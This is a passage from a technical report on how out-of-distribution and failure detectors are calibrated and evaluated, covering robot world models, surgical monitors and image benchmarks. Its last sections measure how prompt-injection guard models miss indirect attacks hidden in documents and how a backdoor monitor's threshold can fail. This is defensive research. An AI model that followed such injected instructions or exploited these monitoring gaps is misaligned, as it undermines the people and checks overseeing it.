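- m is the minimum response of the real system. The true next state moves by at least m × d.
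- L_F is the maximum response of the model. The predicted next state moves by at most L_F × d, and L_F is less than m.
- ε₀ is the model's prediction error for the recorded action.
- K is the maximum sensitivity of the score. If the predicted state moves by some distance, the score changes by at most K times that distance.
- γ is the threshold minus the score of the recorded action, and must be positive.
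- r is the largest distance d for which the bounds on the two responses hold.

All next states are in latent coordinates. For any error level E, the detector accepts every available action that satisfies

(E + ε₀)/(m − L_F) < d ≤ min{r, γ/(K × L_F)},

and the prediction error for each of these actions is greater than E.

The proof has two steps. First, the score can rise by at most K × L_F × d, which is no more than γ when d is within the upper limit, so the score stays at or below the threshold. Second, the true state moves by at least m × d and the predicted state by at most L_F × d, so the gap between them is at least (m − L_F) × d − ε₀, which exceeds E when d is above the lower limit.

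Suppose m = 2, L_F = 0.5, ε₀ = 0.1, E = 1, K = 1 and γ = 1, and r is at least 2. The lower limit is 1.1/1.5, or about 0.73, and the upper limit is 1/0.5 = 2. The detector therefore accepts every action at a distance between about 0.73 and 2 from the recorded one, even though the prediction error exceeds 1. At d = 1.5, the true state moves by at least 3 and the predicted state by at most 0.75. The prediction error is therefore at least 3 − 0.75 − 0.1 = 2.15, but the score rises by at most 0.75, which is less than the margin of 1.

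Better accuracy on recorded actions would not help, because with ε₀ = 0 the range of certain misses starts at 0.67 instead of 0.73. A stronger response would help. If L_F were 1, the lower limit would be 1.1 and the upper limit 1, so no action would satisfy the condition. This would not prove that the detector works, because the proposition's conditions are sufficient for a miss but not necessary.

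The score can also use the action directly. Suppose it can rise by an extra 1 × d because the action is unusual. The upper limit then becomes 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, which is below the lower limit of 0.73, so the proof of a miss no longer applies. This may partly explain why flow matching responded more than nearest neighbours, since the flow receives the action as an input.

The proposition covers accepted prediction errors, which are not always missed OOD inputs or dangerous actions. An action in the range is a missed OOD input only if it lies outside the training data for that state, and the car might still be safe after a badly predicted turn. The proposition also does not give the frequency of such actions in use, which depends on the robot's choices.

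### Training the model to respond

The proposed repair changes the world model before anyone calibrates the detector. Yu and colleagues add a training penalty for weak responses:

average of max(0, g − ‖J‖²).

J is the matrix of derivatives of the predicted state with respect to the action, and ‖J‖² is the sum of its squared entries. The penalty is zero once ‖J‖² reaches the target g. It applies only to training examples with close neighbours, because forcing a strong response where data are sparse could magnify prediction errors. In the car experiment, it applied to the best-supported 30% of examples.

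The method needs no recordings of crashes. It increased training time for the car from 23.1 to 27.6 hours. The developer must recalibrate afterwards because the new model gives different scores.

Yu and colleagues tested the repair by letting a random controller propose actions. In most of these tests, when the detector rejected an action, the robot used the alternative with the lowest score. For the ensemble on the real robot, a separately trained policy that looked several steps ahead decided when to intervene. The real robot was four-legged and took three commands (left, straight and right). Its training data were 60 minutes of collision-free driving.

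| Test | Score | Safe runs, standard model | Safe runs, repaired model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car, 200 trials | Nearest neighbour | 60% | 80% |
| Simulated car, 200 trials | Flow matching | 91% | 96% |
| Simulated car, 200 trials | Ensemble | 38% | 44% |
| Real robot, 50 trials | Nearest neighbour | 24% | 38% |
| Real robot, 50 trials | Flow matching | 90% | 100% |
| Real robot, 50 trials | Ensemble | 15% | 75% |

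The repaired model did better in every row, but some gains are small for the number of trials. If each figure for the simulated car comes from 200 independent trials, the ensemble's 6-point gain has a standard error of about 5 points. On the real robot, flow matching went from 45 safe runs to 50, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The ensemble improved much more, but 15% and 75% of 50 are not whole numbers, so those two figures may come from a different number of runs.

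The block-plucking test had 1,000 simulated trials in which a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. With a fixed control policy, the failure rate was 24.3% without a detector, 19.6% with a detector on the standard model and 15.0% with one on the repaired model. Both detectors had a nominal in-distribution recall of 90%.

In another version of this test, the arm's policy also learned from the world model. At 90% recall, the repair cut failures from 11.8% to 4.7% but raised unfinished runs from 1.3% to 5.3%, so the combined share of failed and unfinished runs fell only from 13.1% to 10.0%. Raising the repaired detector's recall to 95% gave 8.5% failures and 0.7% unfinished runs. Strengthening the response by increasing the target g from 8 to 12 raised the failure rate to 12.8%, slightly worse than with no repair.

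None of these figures is an OOD rejection rate. A run's safety also depends on which action replaces a rejected one. Yu and colleagues report the share of executed actions that the detector still classified as OOD, but a low value can mean that the detector accepts too much. On the real robot with the standard model, the nearest-neighbour detector classified 2.7% of executed actions as OOD, yet only 24% of runs were safe. It had rejected 4.7% of the random controller's commands, close to the 5% of ID inputs that its calibration allowed it to reject.

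Yu and colleagues do not claim that the repair makes predictions accurate for arbitrary actions. The penalty encourages a larger total response, which could still be in the wrong direction or absent for some kinds of action. They also treat changes in the camera images as a separate problem and suggest that these changes affected the real-robot results.

### When a miss makes the robot too cautious

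In the car example, accepting a bad prediction can lead the robot into danger. In Seo and Bajcsy's system, LUCID, it usually has the opposite effect, because LUCID uses the detector to decide which disasters are plausible.

A robot serving an egg cannot see how much oil is on the spatula, so the same movement may succeed or flip the egg. LUCID chooses actions that still work in the worst plausible case. To find that case, a second network alters the world model's predictions to make the outcome as bad as possible. The altered prediction must stay close to the original, and the OOD detector should accept the resulting state. Calibration on whole trajectories sets both thresholds.

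If the detector accepts an impossible state, the second network can wrongly predict a disaster from it, and the robot then treats a safe situation as unsafe. Seo and Bajcsy measured this on two simulated cars for which they could calculate the true answer. One car's steering reversed at random, and the other drifted unpredictably. They compared LUCID with a version that had no OOD check.

| Car | Safe states classed as unsafe, with check | Safe states classed as unsafe, without check | Unsafe states classed as safe, with check | Unsafe states classed as safe, without check |
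|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing steering | 3.7% | 38.1% | 4.6% | 0.1% |
| Random drift | 2.3% | 75.9% | 6.6% | 0.0% |

Removing the check is the same as using a detector that accepts everything, so these figures show the effect of missing every implausible state. A detector that misses only some of them would probably do less damage.

Too much caution did not always prevent accidents. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to tilt one block so that another slid onto a third. With one of the control policies tested, LUCID completed 73% of runs and failed in 19%. Without the OOD check, it completed none and still failed in 43%, possibly because a robot that predicts failure after every action cannot tell good actions from bad ones. Seo and Bajcsy observed this problem when a real robot chose between candidate actions for serving the egg.

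The direction of the error depends on whether the search is for the best or the worst outcome. When Seo and Bajcsy made the second network search for the best outcome instead of the worst, removing the OOD check raised the share of unsafe states classed as safe from 5.9% to 31.8%. LUCID also trains a policy to find safe actions, and this policy can exploit false predictions in the same way. LUCID therefore penalises predictions the model is uncertain about when training the policy.

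The recall guarantee is also weaker in such a search. Seo and Bajcsy calibrate on states from real runs, but the second network steers the imagined states away from that distribution, and they warn that coverage may weaken as a result. They enforce the two limits through penalties, so the network can still produce some states the detector would reject.

### Failure detectors calibrated on successful runs

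A related kind of detector monitors the robot during a task and raises an alarm if the run appears to be failing. Developers can calibrate it on successful runs alone. P is then the distribution of successful runs, ID recall is the probability that a successful run finishes without an alarm, and β is the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm.

#### Changes of plan

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a monitor called STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency) for policies that plan several actions at a time. If a policy plans ten actions, carries out four and then plans again, the last six actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first six of the new one, so the monitor can compare them.

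Such a policy may have several good options, like passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, so two random plans can differ even when nothing is wrong. STAC samples many plans at each step and measures the distance between the distributions of plans from successive steps. It adds up these distances over the run and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. The distances are never negative, so the final total is the highest of the run. Agia calibrates the threshold on these final totals.

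Agia's guarantee limits the probability of a false alarm during a new successful run, if that run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs. It does not cover detecting failures, and Agia notes that a guarantee that did would require calibration data from both successful and failed runs. Such a guarantee may still be possible for known kinds of failure.

Agia calibrated STAC on ten successful runs in which a real robot pushed a chair under a table. In the test, STAC detected eight of ten failures and raised a false alarm in one of ten successful runs. Ten calibration runs are too few to guarantee 95% recall.

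STAC responds to erratic behaviour, so it can miss a robot that is consistently wrong, such as one that sticks to its plan while putting an object in the wrong place. In simulated tests where the policy mostly failed in this way, STAC detected 44% of failures. Agia therefore combined STAC with a vision-language model that assesses from video whether the robot is making progress. The combination detected 93% of the failures in those tests, but its false-alarm rate was 7 percentage points higher than with STAC alone. In the chair test it detected all ten failures, again with one false alarm.

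A monitor that only detects unfamiliar images has a different weakness, since it can raise false alarms when the policy succeeds. In a simulated box-closing task with boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the policy succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors that compared image features with those from the calibration runs raised an alarm in every successful run. The best version of STAC raised no alarm in 93% of the successful runs and detected 99% of the failures.

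#### One world model with several scores

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) report a larger test in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, covering four surgical tasks, two in simulation and two on a physical robot with synthetic tissue. They calibrated on 19 successful runs for each task, the minimum for a 5% false-rejection rate.

Their guarantee covers only false alarms and applies separately to each of two cameras. The test set contained 80 successful runs and 320 failed ones, with 20 types of failure. An alarm counted as a detection only if it came after the failure started.

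The world model predicts what the camera should show four frames later, given the recent images and the robot's commands. Huang and colleagues calculated three scores from the same model. Their main score measures how unlikely the observed result is under the predicted distribution. The second measures the distance between the observed result and a single prediction. The third measures how widely 16 sampled predictions vary.

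| Score | Failures detected, fixed camera | Failures detected, wrist camera | False alarms, fixed camera | False alarms, wrist camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely result | 46.2% | 95.6% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Distance from one prediction | 23.4% | 19.7% | 1.2% | 7.5% |
| Spread of predictions | 1.6% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

All six detectors used the same calibration runs and the same false-alarm target, but their detection rates ranged from 1.6% to 95.6%. The spread of predictions measures the model's uncertainty about what should happen. It does not use the observed result, so it can stay low when the model confidently predicts success but the robot drops the needle.

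If a world model underestimates the effect of an action, the real result may differ from the prediction and raise the score. But unlike checking the prediction in advance, this comparison can only happen after the robot has acted. On average, the wrist-camera detector raised its alarm 0.98 seconds after the failure began. This may be soon enough to recover a dropped needle but too late to prevent an injury.

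Detection rates varied widely by type of failure, which the averages don't show. The fixed-camera detector caught all 40 runs in which simulated blood obscured the view, but none of the 20 runs with an insecure grip on the needle. The wrist-camera detector caught 18 of those 20, probably because it had a closer view of the instrument. A surgical team with only a fixed camera should therefore not expect the 95.6% detection rate.

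Detection also depended on how the failures arose. The researchers caused 230 failures deliberately, for example by opening the gripper or moving the tissue, and the other 90 arose naturally from the policy's mistakes. The wrist-camera detector caught 98.7% of the deliberate failures and 87.8% of the natural ones. The fixed-camera detector caught 56.5% and 20.0%. A test set with a larger share of natural failures would therefore have given lower overall detection rates.

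#### The same detector on different shifts

*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) tests policies that turn images and written instructions into robot movements. Its detector makes four copies of the policy and adds small random changes to their weights. The score is how much the next actions from the original and the copies differ, averaged over recent steps.

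For each group of tasks, they set the threshold using 50 successful runs under normal conditions and then tested the detector in altered scenes. The detector separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.961 when they moved the objects in tasks about spatial relationships, but 0.640 when they moved the objects in tasks that involved handling different items. Three of the four comparison methods did worse than chance on the second shift. One of them, which measured how much the policy's randomly sampled actions varied, had an AUROC of 0.943 on the first shift and 0.484 on the second.

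The recall guarantee does not cover successful runs in the altered scenes. On the harder shift, the average of the detector's failure detection rate and its recall on successful runs was 61.3%. Lee and Har mark results in which either rate is below 40%, and they did not mark this one. Neither rate can therefore exceed about 83%, so the detector raised false alarms in at least 17% of the successful runs.

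## Measuring rejection on shifted test data

β has a separate value for every Q, so a developer has to measure it on inputs from each shift that matters. Each test takes five steps.

1. List the kinds of shift that the detector is likely to meet or must not miss.
2. Collect independent inputs for each kind, and lock some kinds away before development starts.
3. Freeze the score, then calibrate the threshold on ID inputs.
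4. Run the detector on every kind of shift at that one threshold.
5. Report β for each kind with a confidence interval, next to ID recall on fresh ID inputs.

For the German sign detector, the list might include Austrian signs, snow, advertisements and a broken camera. The broken camera is easy to leave out because its images seem easy to reject. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) tested detectors for ImageNet classifiers on 17 kinds of synthetic image, including plain black, white and grey ones. One detector, which applied Mahalanobis distance to a pretrained network, did well on average on photographs of new objects, but at 95% ID recall it accepted every plain black, white and grey image.

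The single threshold in step 4 matters because benchmarks often set a new threshold for each OOD set, which nobody can do once a detector is in use. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested two detectors trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN and SNGP, each at one threshold with 95% ID recall. ODIN adjusts a classifier's confidence, and SNGP's final layer responds to distance from the training data.

| Detector | β on small ImageNet photographs | β on photographs of scenes | β on house numbers |
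|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 95.7% | 88.6% | 49.1% |
| SNGP | 85.9% | 95.0% | 95.1% |

ODIN averages 78% but misses half of the house numbers. An average within one OOD set can be just as misleading. The best detector that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested on their 64 classes of new objects missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often labelled as sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it labelled as bagels.

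### How much a test supports

Suppose the detector rejects all 100 snow images in a test. If its true miss rate is m, the probability of seeing no misses in n independent inputs is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest m for which this probability is still 5% or more is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

With no misses in n = 100 snow images, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is 2.95%, so the test supports a β of at least 97% for snow. One miss would raise the bound to 4.7%, and three would raise it to 7.6%. To show a miss rate below 1% at the same confidence level, the developer needs 299 snow images without a miss.

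The images must be independent draws from Q. If the 100 images come from ten snowstorms and the detector always treats images from the same storm alike, the test has only ten independent inputs, and the bound is 26%.

Testing on more images from one OOD distribution Q reduces the uncertainty about the miss rate on Q, but not on other distributions. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) measured the miss rates of eight image classifiers on repeated random draws of 655 images from each of 14 OOD sets. The miss rate typically varied by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points between draws from the same set, while the spread between sets was 12.7 to 16.4 points, about nine times as large.

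The same formula applies to kinds of shift if a developer can draw them at random from all the kinds that might occur. A kind counts as missed if its β falls below the required level. If the developer draws five kinds and the detector misses none, up to 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%, of all kinds could still be missed. To get that figure below 10%, the developer would need to draw 29 kinds with none missed, however many images each contains.

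Developers can rarely draw kinds of shift at random. There is no complete list to draw from and no agreed way to count kinds, since wet snow and dry snow could be one kind or two. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose their 64 classes deliberately because nobody can sample at random from the concepts that might turn up in use. In practice, developers test the shifts they thought of and could get data for, which are probably also the ones they had in mind when they designed the detector. Because these shifts are picked by hand, even the 45% bound does not hold for them.

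### Keeping some shifts out of development

A detector can do well on a shift because its developer tuned it on that shift. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a test with three datasets to expose this. The developer chooses the detector's settings using ID data and one set of outliers, then measures accuracy on ID data and a second set of outliers of a different kind. Across 308 combinations of datasets, Shafaei and colleagues found that the usual test, which uses the same kind of outlier in both stages, gave overly optimistic results.

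Recent work with vision-language models, which measure how well an image matches a piece of text, shows how a small choice can have this effect. One type of detector compares the image with the names of the known classes and with a list of other names, and rejects it if the other names match too well. In one version, a language model writes the list in response to one of three prompts. Rozumnyi and colleagues used the prompt that worked best on their own OOD set, where it gave an average β of 29.8%, against 21.6% and 16.6% for the other two. On photographs of places, the same prompt gave 33.1%, while the best of the three gave 45.6%. They published the results for all three prompts, so readers can see how much the choice mattered. A paper that reported only the 29.8% would overstate what a developer could expect on a new shift.

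They also used the correct names of the objects in the test images as the list. This raised average β on their set to 86.2%, compared with 41.4% for the best list written without those names. They treat the higher figure as a limit on what better lists could achieve.

Pretraining can also expose a model to a reserved shift, as pretraining on ImageNet-21K did for ImageNet-OOD. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of industrial images, notes that developers frequently pretrain on ImageNet-21K. A shift also stops being reserved once the developer changes the detector in response to results on it, so the next version needs a new reserved shift.

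Searching for misses usefully supplements fixed test sets. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) used a generative model to produce plausible outliers and searched for the ones that a detector accepted most confidently. They found weaknesses that earlier tests had not revealed. The share of misses in such a search is not an estimate of β, because the search selects for inputs that the detector gets wrong.

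### Conformal corrections to AUROC and FPR

Published results usually give AUROC or FPR at 95% TPR, and both depend on the particular sample of test inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol propose a correction for part of this uncertainty. They count OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR at 95% TPR is the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector rejects 95% of OOD inputs (β = 95%).

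In a finite ID sample, the measured share of rejected inputs may be lower than the true share. The correction raises the measured share at every threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of ID sample, the true share is then no higher than the corrected one at any threshold. The simplest version adds

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of ID inputs. For δ = 1%, this is 1.6 percentage points with 10,000 inputs and 5.1 points with 1,000. For their main results, Novello and colleagues used a more complicated correction that is smaller where the detector rejects few ID inputs. The conformal AUROC is the area under the ROC curve redrawn with the corrected shares, and the conformal FPR at 95% TPR is the ordinary value after the same correction.

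On the OpenOOD benchmark with δ = 1%, the correction lowered AUROC by between one and two points for most methods, which matters because the leading method in this field often wins by a fraction of a point. For a nearest-neighbour detector with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and near OOD sets, AUROC fell from 90.7% to 89.7%, and the share of ID inputs rejected when β is 95% rose from 34.5% to 36.7%.

The correction removes only the risk that a lucky ID sample has made the detector look better than it is. The β values on the curve come uncorrected from the OOD test images. A developer could apply the same method to the OOD scores, but the result would still apply only to the distribution Q that those images came from. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 58.8% on near OOD sets and 70.1% on far ones. The correction took about two points off each, much less than the eleven-point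 difference between near and far sets.

### ID objects in OOD test sets

Some OOD test sets contain many images of known objects, and a detector is marked wrong for accepting them. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the sets commonly used with ImageNet classifiers and found two causes. Some supposedly new classes overlap with known ones, such as "hayfield" with ImageNet's "hay". In other cases, the class is new but the image also contains a known object, such as a plane in a photograph of the sky.

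The table combines their counts with later measurements by Rozumnyi and colleagues, who tested a strong recent classifier on both the full sets and the cleaned samples. Each β is the highest value among 21 detectors at 95% in-distribution recall.

| OOD set | Images with ID objects | β on the full set | β on the cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 74.7% | 90.8% |
| Species | 57.0% | 59.8% | 84.9% |
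| SSB hard (other ImageNet classes) | 41.6% | 66.9% | 76.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 78.8% | 90.3% |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 4.9% | 94.2% | 95.7% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 98.8% | 99.5% |

The cleaned samples are small. The cleaned Species sample has 172 images, so its β of 84.9% has a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 90%.

If a share c of the set contains ID objects and the detector rejects a share r of those images, then

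measured β = (1 − c) × true β + c × r.

If r were 5%, as it is for ordinary ID inputs, a perfect detector would appear to have a β of only 46% on Species. The figures in the table imply that r was closer to 40%, although different detectors were best on the two versions of the set. Detectors evidently distinguish many of these images from ordinary ImageNet photographs, perhaps because the known object is small or in the background. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as ID if it contains any known object. This report defines OOD by the distribution an image came from, so some of the images they removed would still be OOD. Cleaning therefore corrects the labels for one purpose, testing whether a detector recognises new kinds of object.

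Contamination can also make a weaker network score above a stronger one. In one example, a strong network recognised a pole beside an empty desert road and its detector accepted the image, which the benchmark counted as a miss. A weaker network did not recognise the pole, so its detector rejected the image, which the benchmark counted as correct.

Later researchers have taken more care. Bitterwolf and colleagues released NINCO, a set of 5,879 individually inspected images. *COSTARR* (2025) takes its main OOD images from the two cleanest sets in the table and warns against reading too much into results on contaminated ones. But inspection cannot always settle whether an image is OOD. Rozumnyi and colleagues reviewed 2,597 ImageNet validation images that earlier annotators could not assign to any class. They confirmed 655 as OOD, found known objects in 962 and could not decide on the other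 980. They left those 980 out of the test, but a detector in use has to accept or reject such images.

The opposite mistake is to test on a class that the detector was trained on. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, measured an AUROC of 0.326 for a detector that was supposed to find memos among other documents. The training data still contained memos, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC was 0.911. An AUROC as far below chance as 0.326 looks suspicious, but Mahalanobis distance scored 0.555 on the same faulty test, which a reader could easily attribute to a weak detector.

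Balachandran suggests checking for this error by training a simple classifier on labeled data to separate the OOD class from the ID data. If the classifier separates them almost perfectly but every ordinary detector has an AUROC below 0.65, the test may be faulty. The check flagged 18 of 20 deliberately faulty tests and 1 of 32 sound ones. It also flagged 1 of 24 standard benchmark pairs, but that pair is hard rather than faulty.

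### Benchmark results in 2025 and 2026

Results still vary widely between OOD sets. With the same classifier as in the table above, the best β was 83.1% on NINCO, 81.2% on ImageNet-OOD and 35.0% on 655 images collected by Rozumnyi and colleagues. Those 655 images are unusually hard because people had originally accepted them as examples of ImageNet classes, so 35% is not an estimate of β for OOD inputs in general.

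These figures are also optimistic, since each comes from the detector that did best on that set. Seven of the 21 detectors came first on at least one of the 15 sets, and a developer has to choose a detector before knowing which shift will occur.

The ranking of methods can reverse from one test set to another. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, *RankOOD* (2025) lists an ensemble version of Mahalanobis distance with an AUROC of 98.2% on handwritten digits and 43.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 76.1% and 78.5% for plain classifier confidence. The ranking of name lists for vision-language models can also reverse. A list drawn from a general dictionary gave a β of 98.8% on plants and 25.4% on the 655 hard images, while a list of close relatives of the known classes gave 59.6% and 41.4%.

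In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), Noda, Miyai and colleagues report that recent methods had come to score too high on conventional benchmarks to be told apart. They built three harder benchmarks, and no method based on CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, was consistently best on them. In 2021, Tajwar and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion about older methods.

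### OOD rejection or error detection

A high β is useful only if rejecting OOD inputs is the right goal. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues dispute that goal in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, arguing that designers should judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it catches.

One of their reasons is that the boundary of "OOD" is arbitrary. They brightened CIFAR-10 test images in three steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Researchers could disagree about the step at which the images become OOD, but each prediction is either right or wrong. If any brightening counts as a shift, a perfect OOD detector rejects every image at the first step, including the 80.4% that the classifier labels correctly.

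The other reason is that their simulated perfect detector let through the classifier's errors on ID inputs. In tests with new kinds of object, it typically caught less than 93% of the classifier's wrong predictions. That figure depends heavily on the mix of inputs. If a classifier mislabels 5% of ID inputs and there are as many new objects as ID inputs, a perfect OOD detector catches 95% of the errors. If new objects make up 1% of inputs, it catches 17%.

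Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors in 54 settings. Ranking the monitors by how well they detected OOD data gave different results from ranking them by how well they caught errors, so a developer who wants to catch errors could choose the wrong monitor by comparing OOD results.

There is also a good case for OOD rejection. Guérin and colleagues accept that a classifier cannot be right about an object for which it has no label, so a detector that fails to reject such an object also misses an error. When a known object appears in new conditions, the classifier may be right, but the developer cannot know this in advance. Shafaei and colleagues point out that a model's measured error rate no longer predicts its performance once inputs come from a different distribution. A classifier may label most snowy signs correctly, but its accuracy on dry German roads is no evidence that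 it will. Rejecting the snowy signs keeps the system within the conditions in which that accuracy was measured.

Shafaei and colleagues also separate the decision to reject from the classifier's own task, so a developer can replace the classifier without changing which test inputs the detector should reject. In error detection, replacing the classifier does change which inputs should be rejected, because the new classifier makes different mistakes.

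Unknown shifts are a problem for error detection too. The share of errors that a monitor catches varies with Q, as β does, and measuring it for a given Q requires labelled examples from that Q.

A developer can measure rejection of shifted inputs and rejection of misclassified inputs in the same test by recording where each input came from and whether the model's output was correct. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) notes that the two tasks use the same AUROC formula with different labels. Suppose a classifier mislabels 200 of 1,000 images of snowy signs. Detector A rejects 300 of the images, including 180 of the mislabelled ones, and detector B rejects 500, including 100 of the mislabelled ones. B has the higher β, at 50% against 30%, but A catches 90% of the errors and B only 50%. A manufacturer that wants the car to keep reading signs in snow should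 choose A. One that has not approved the system for snow should prefer B, although neither detector probably rejects enough images for that purpose.

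## Telling a misplaced threshold from an uninformative score

A test on shifted data shows how many inputs a detector misses but not why it misses them. The threshold may be wrong for the new setting, which the developer can fix by recalibrating. Or the score may give the shifted inputs the same values as ordinary ones, in which case the developer needs a different score.

### The re-tuned threshold test

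A short test separates the two causes.

1. Collect ordinary inputs from the new setting and check that they really are ordinary.
2. Set a new threshold on them at the same false-rejection rate as before.
3. Measure β for the missed kind of input at the new threshold.

If β recovers, the old threshold was misplaced. If β stays low, the score does not separate the two kinds of input at that false-rejection rate, and recalibrating cannot help.

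Two sets of made-up scores show the difference. The detector screens messages for attacks, and the developer allows it to reject 20% of benign messages. With four benign scores per setting, the threshold is the highest of the four.

| Messages | Scores | Threshold they set |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, old setting | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Benign, new setting | 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10 | 0.10 |
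| Attacks, new setting | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 | |

The new threshold catches all four attacks, all of which the old one misses. Benign messages score lower in the new setting, so the old threshold was too high.

| Messages | Scores | Threshold they set |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, old setting | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Benign, new setting | 0.10, 0.25, 0.35, 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Attacks, new setting | 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | |

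Here both thresholds miss every attack. To catch all four, the threshold would have to be below 0.15, where the detector would also reject three of the four benign messages. The AUROC is 0.44, slightly worse than chance, compared with 1 in the first table.

Some cases fall between these two. Suppose every attack scores higher than 94% of benign messages and lower than the other 6%. The AUROC is then 0.94, but a detector with a 5% false-rejection rate misses every attack, while one with a 7% rate catches them all. A developer whose detector fails the test should check β at slightly higher false-rejection rates before discarding the score.

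Recalibrating can also lower β. If the old threshold rejects far more benign messages in the new setting than the developer intended, some of its detections occur only because it is too strict, and a correct threshold would lose them.

### Detectors that screen inputs to language models

Many language-model services run each input through a detector before the model acts on it. Here P is the benign traffic, each kind of attack is a separate Q, and β is the share of that kind the detector blocks. Security papers call a false rejection a false alarm. Developers usually train these detectors on examples of attacks, but a threshold set on benign traffic still gives no guarantee about β for a new kind of attack.

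In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) ran the re-tuned threshold test on three released detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million- and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to allow 1% false alarms on 399 benign prompts, then kept it fixed while testing on indirect attacks, in which a document that the model reads contains an attacker's instruction. Of these attacks, 60 inserted harmful content such as scams, and 150 changed the model's behaviour without harmful content. The attacks came from the same collection as 778 benign documents used in the test.

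A fourth detector was a general language model used to judge whether an input contained an attack. Its score was the probability it assigned to the answer "yes". The table gives the results for the 150 attacks without harmful content.

| Detector | AUROC | Benign documents rejected, old threshold | Attacks missed, old threshold | Attacks missed, re-tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.424 | 39.7% | 69.3% | 99.3% |
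| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 0.625 | 14.5% | 69.3% | 96.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 0.585 | 2.7% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Language-model judge | 0.909 | 0.1% | 80.5% | Not reported |

The shift does not account for all the misses in the fourth column, because at the same thresholds the three released detectors also missed 55%, 53% and 84% of the direct attacks in the dataset that supplied the calibration prompts.

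ProtectAI-v2's score is uninformative on these documents. Its old threshold caught 31% of the attacks but rejected 40% of the benign documents, so rejecting 40% of all documents at random would have caught more attacks. Restoring the 1% false-alarm rate meant raising the threshold to the top of the scale, where the detector caught only one of the 150 attacks. It also caught only one of the 60 attacks with harmful content.

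In a separate experiment, Biswas found that Prompt-Guard-2 scores depended on whether the wording was harmful and hardly at all on whether a document contained an instruction. This fits the larger model's results at the old threshold, where it missed only 22% of the attacks with harmful content. But the model also had 14.5% false alarms at that threshold, and it missed 68% of those attacks at the re-tuned one.

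Biswas attributes the judge's failure entirely to its threshold. The threshold was clearly too high for these documents, since it produced a tenth of the intended false alarms. How much a lower one would recover is less certain, because the evidence is the judge's AUROC, not its miss rate at a re-tuned threshold. Lowering the threshold cannot reduce β below its current 19.5%, and an AUROC of 0.909 limits β at 1% false alarms to 0.909/0.99, or 92%, so β could be anywhere between the two. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 had a similar AUROC of 0.894 on attacks with harmful content, and it still missed two-thirds of them after its threshold was re-tuned.

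#### Two checks that can miss the problem

Sending borderline inputs to a person would catch few of the attacks that the released detectors missed, because those attacks had average scores of roughly 0.001 to 0.007. Two small open models with no other defence followed 41% and 43% of the inserted instructions, and the missed attacks succeeded about as often as the caught ones.

Another common check is whether the scores match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of inputs scoring 0.2 are attacks. Researchers call this calibration too, although it doesn't involve setting a threshold. On the documents with harmful content, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had an average error of only 0.062 by this measure, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.907. The overall error can hide such failures when attacks are rare. Here they made up 60 of the 838 documents, so scoring every attack near zero could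 add at most 60/838, or 0.07, to the overall error.

### A signal that outlasts its threshold

*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of a threshold that needs moving. Its detector looks for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model that stay dormant until a trigger appears. It monitors the model's output during generation and does not screen the input.

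The detector uses the acceptance rate from speculative decoding, a technique that speeds up text generation. A small draft model proposes the next few words or word fragments, and the large model accepts or rejects each one. When a backdoor activates, the large model starts generating text that a clean draft model predicts poorly, so the large model accepts fewer proposals. The score is how far the acceptance rate falls below its normal level.

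The normal acceptance rate depends on the task. On average, the large model accepted about 83% of proposals when solving maths problems and 68% when summarising articles. If acceptance rates for each task are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, flagging rates below 70% gives 5% false alarms on maths problems but 59% on ordinary summaries. A threshold set for 5% false alarms on summaries would be 55%. It would miss a backdoor that reduced acceptance on a maths problem to 60%, even though that is nearly three standard deviations below the maths average.

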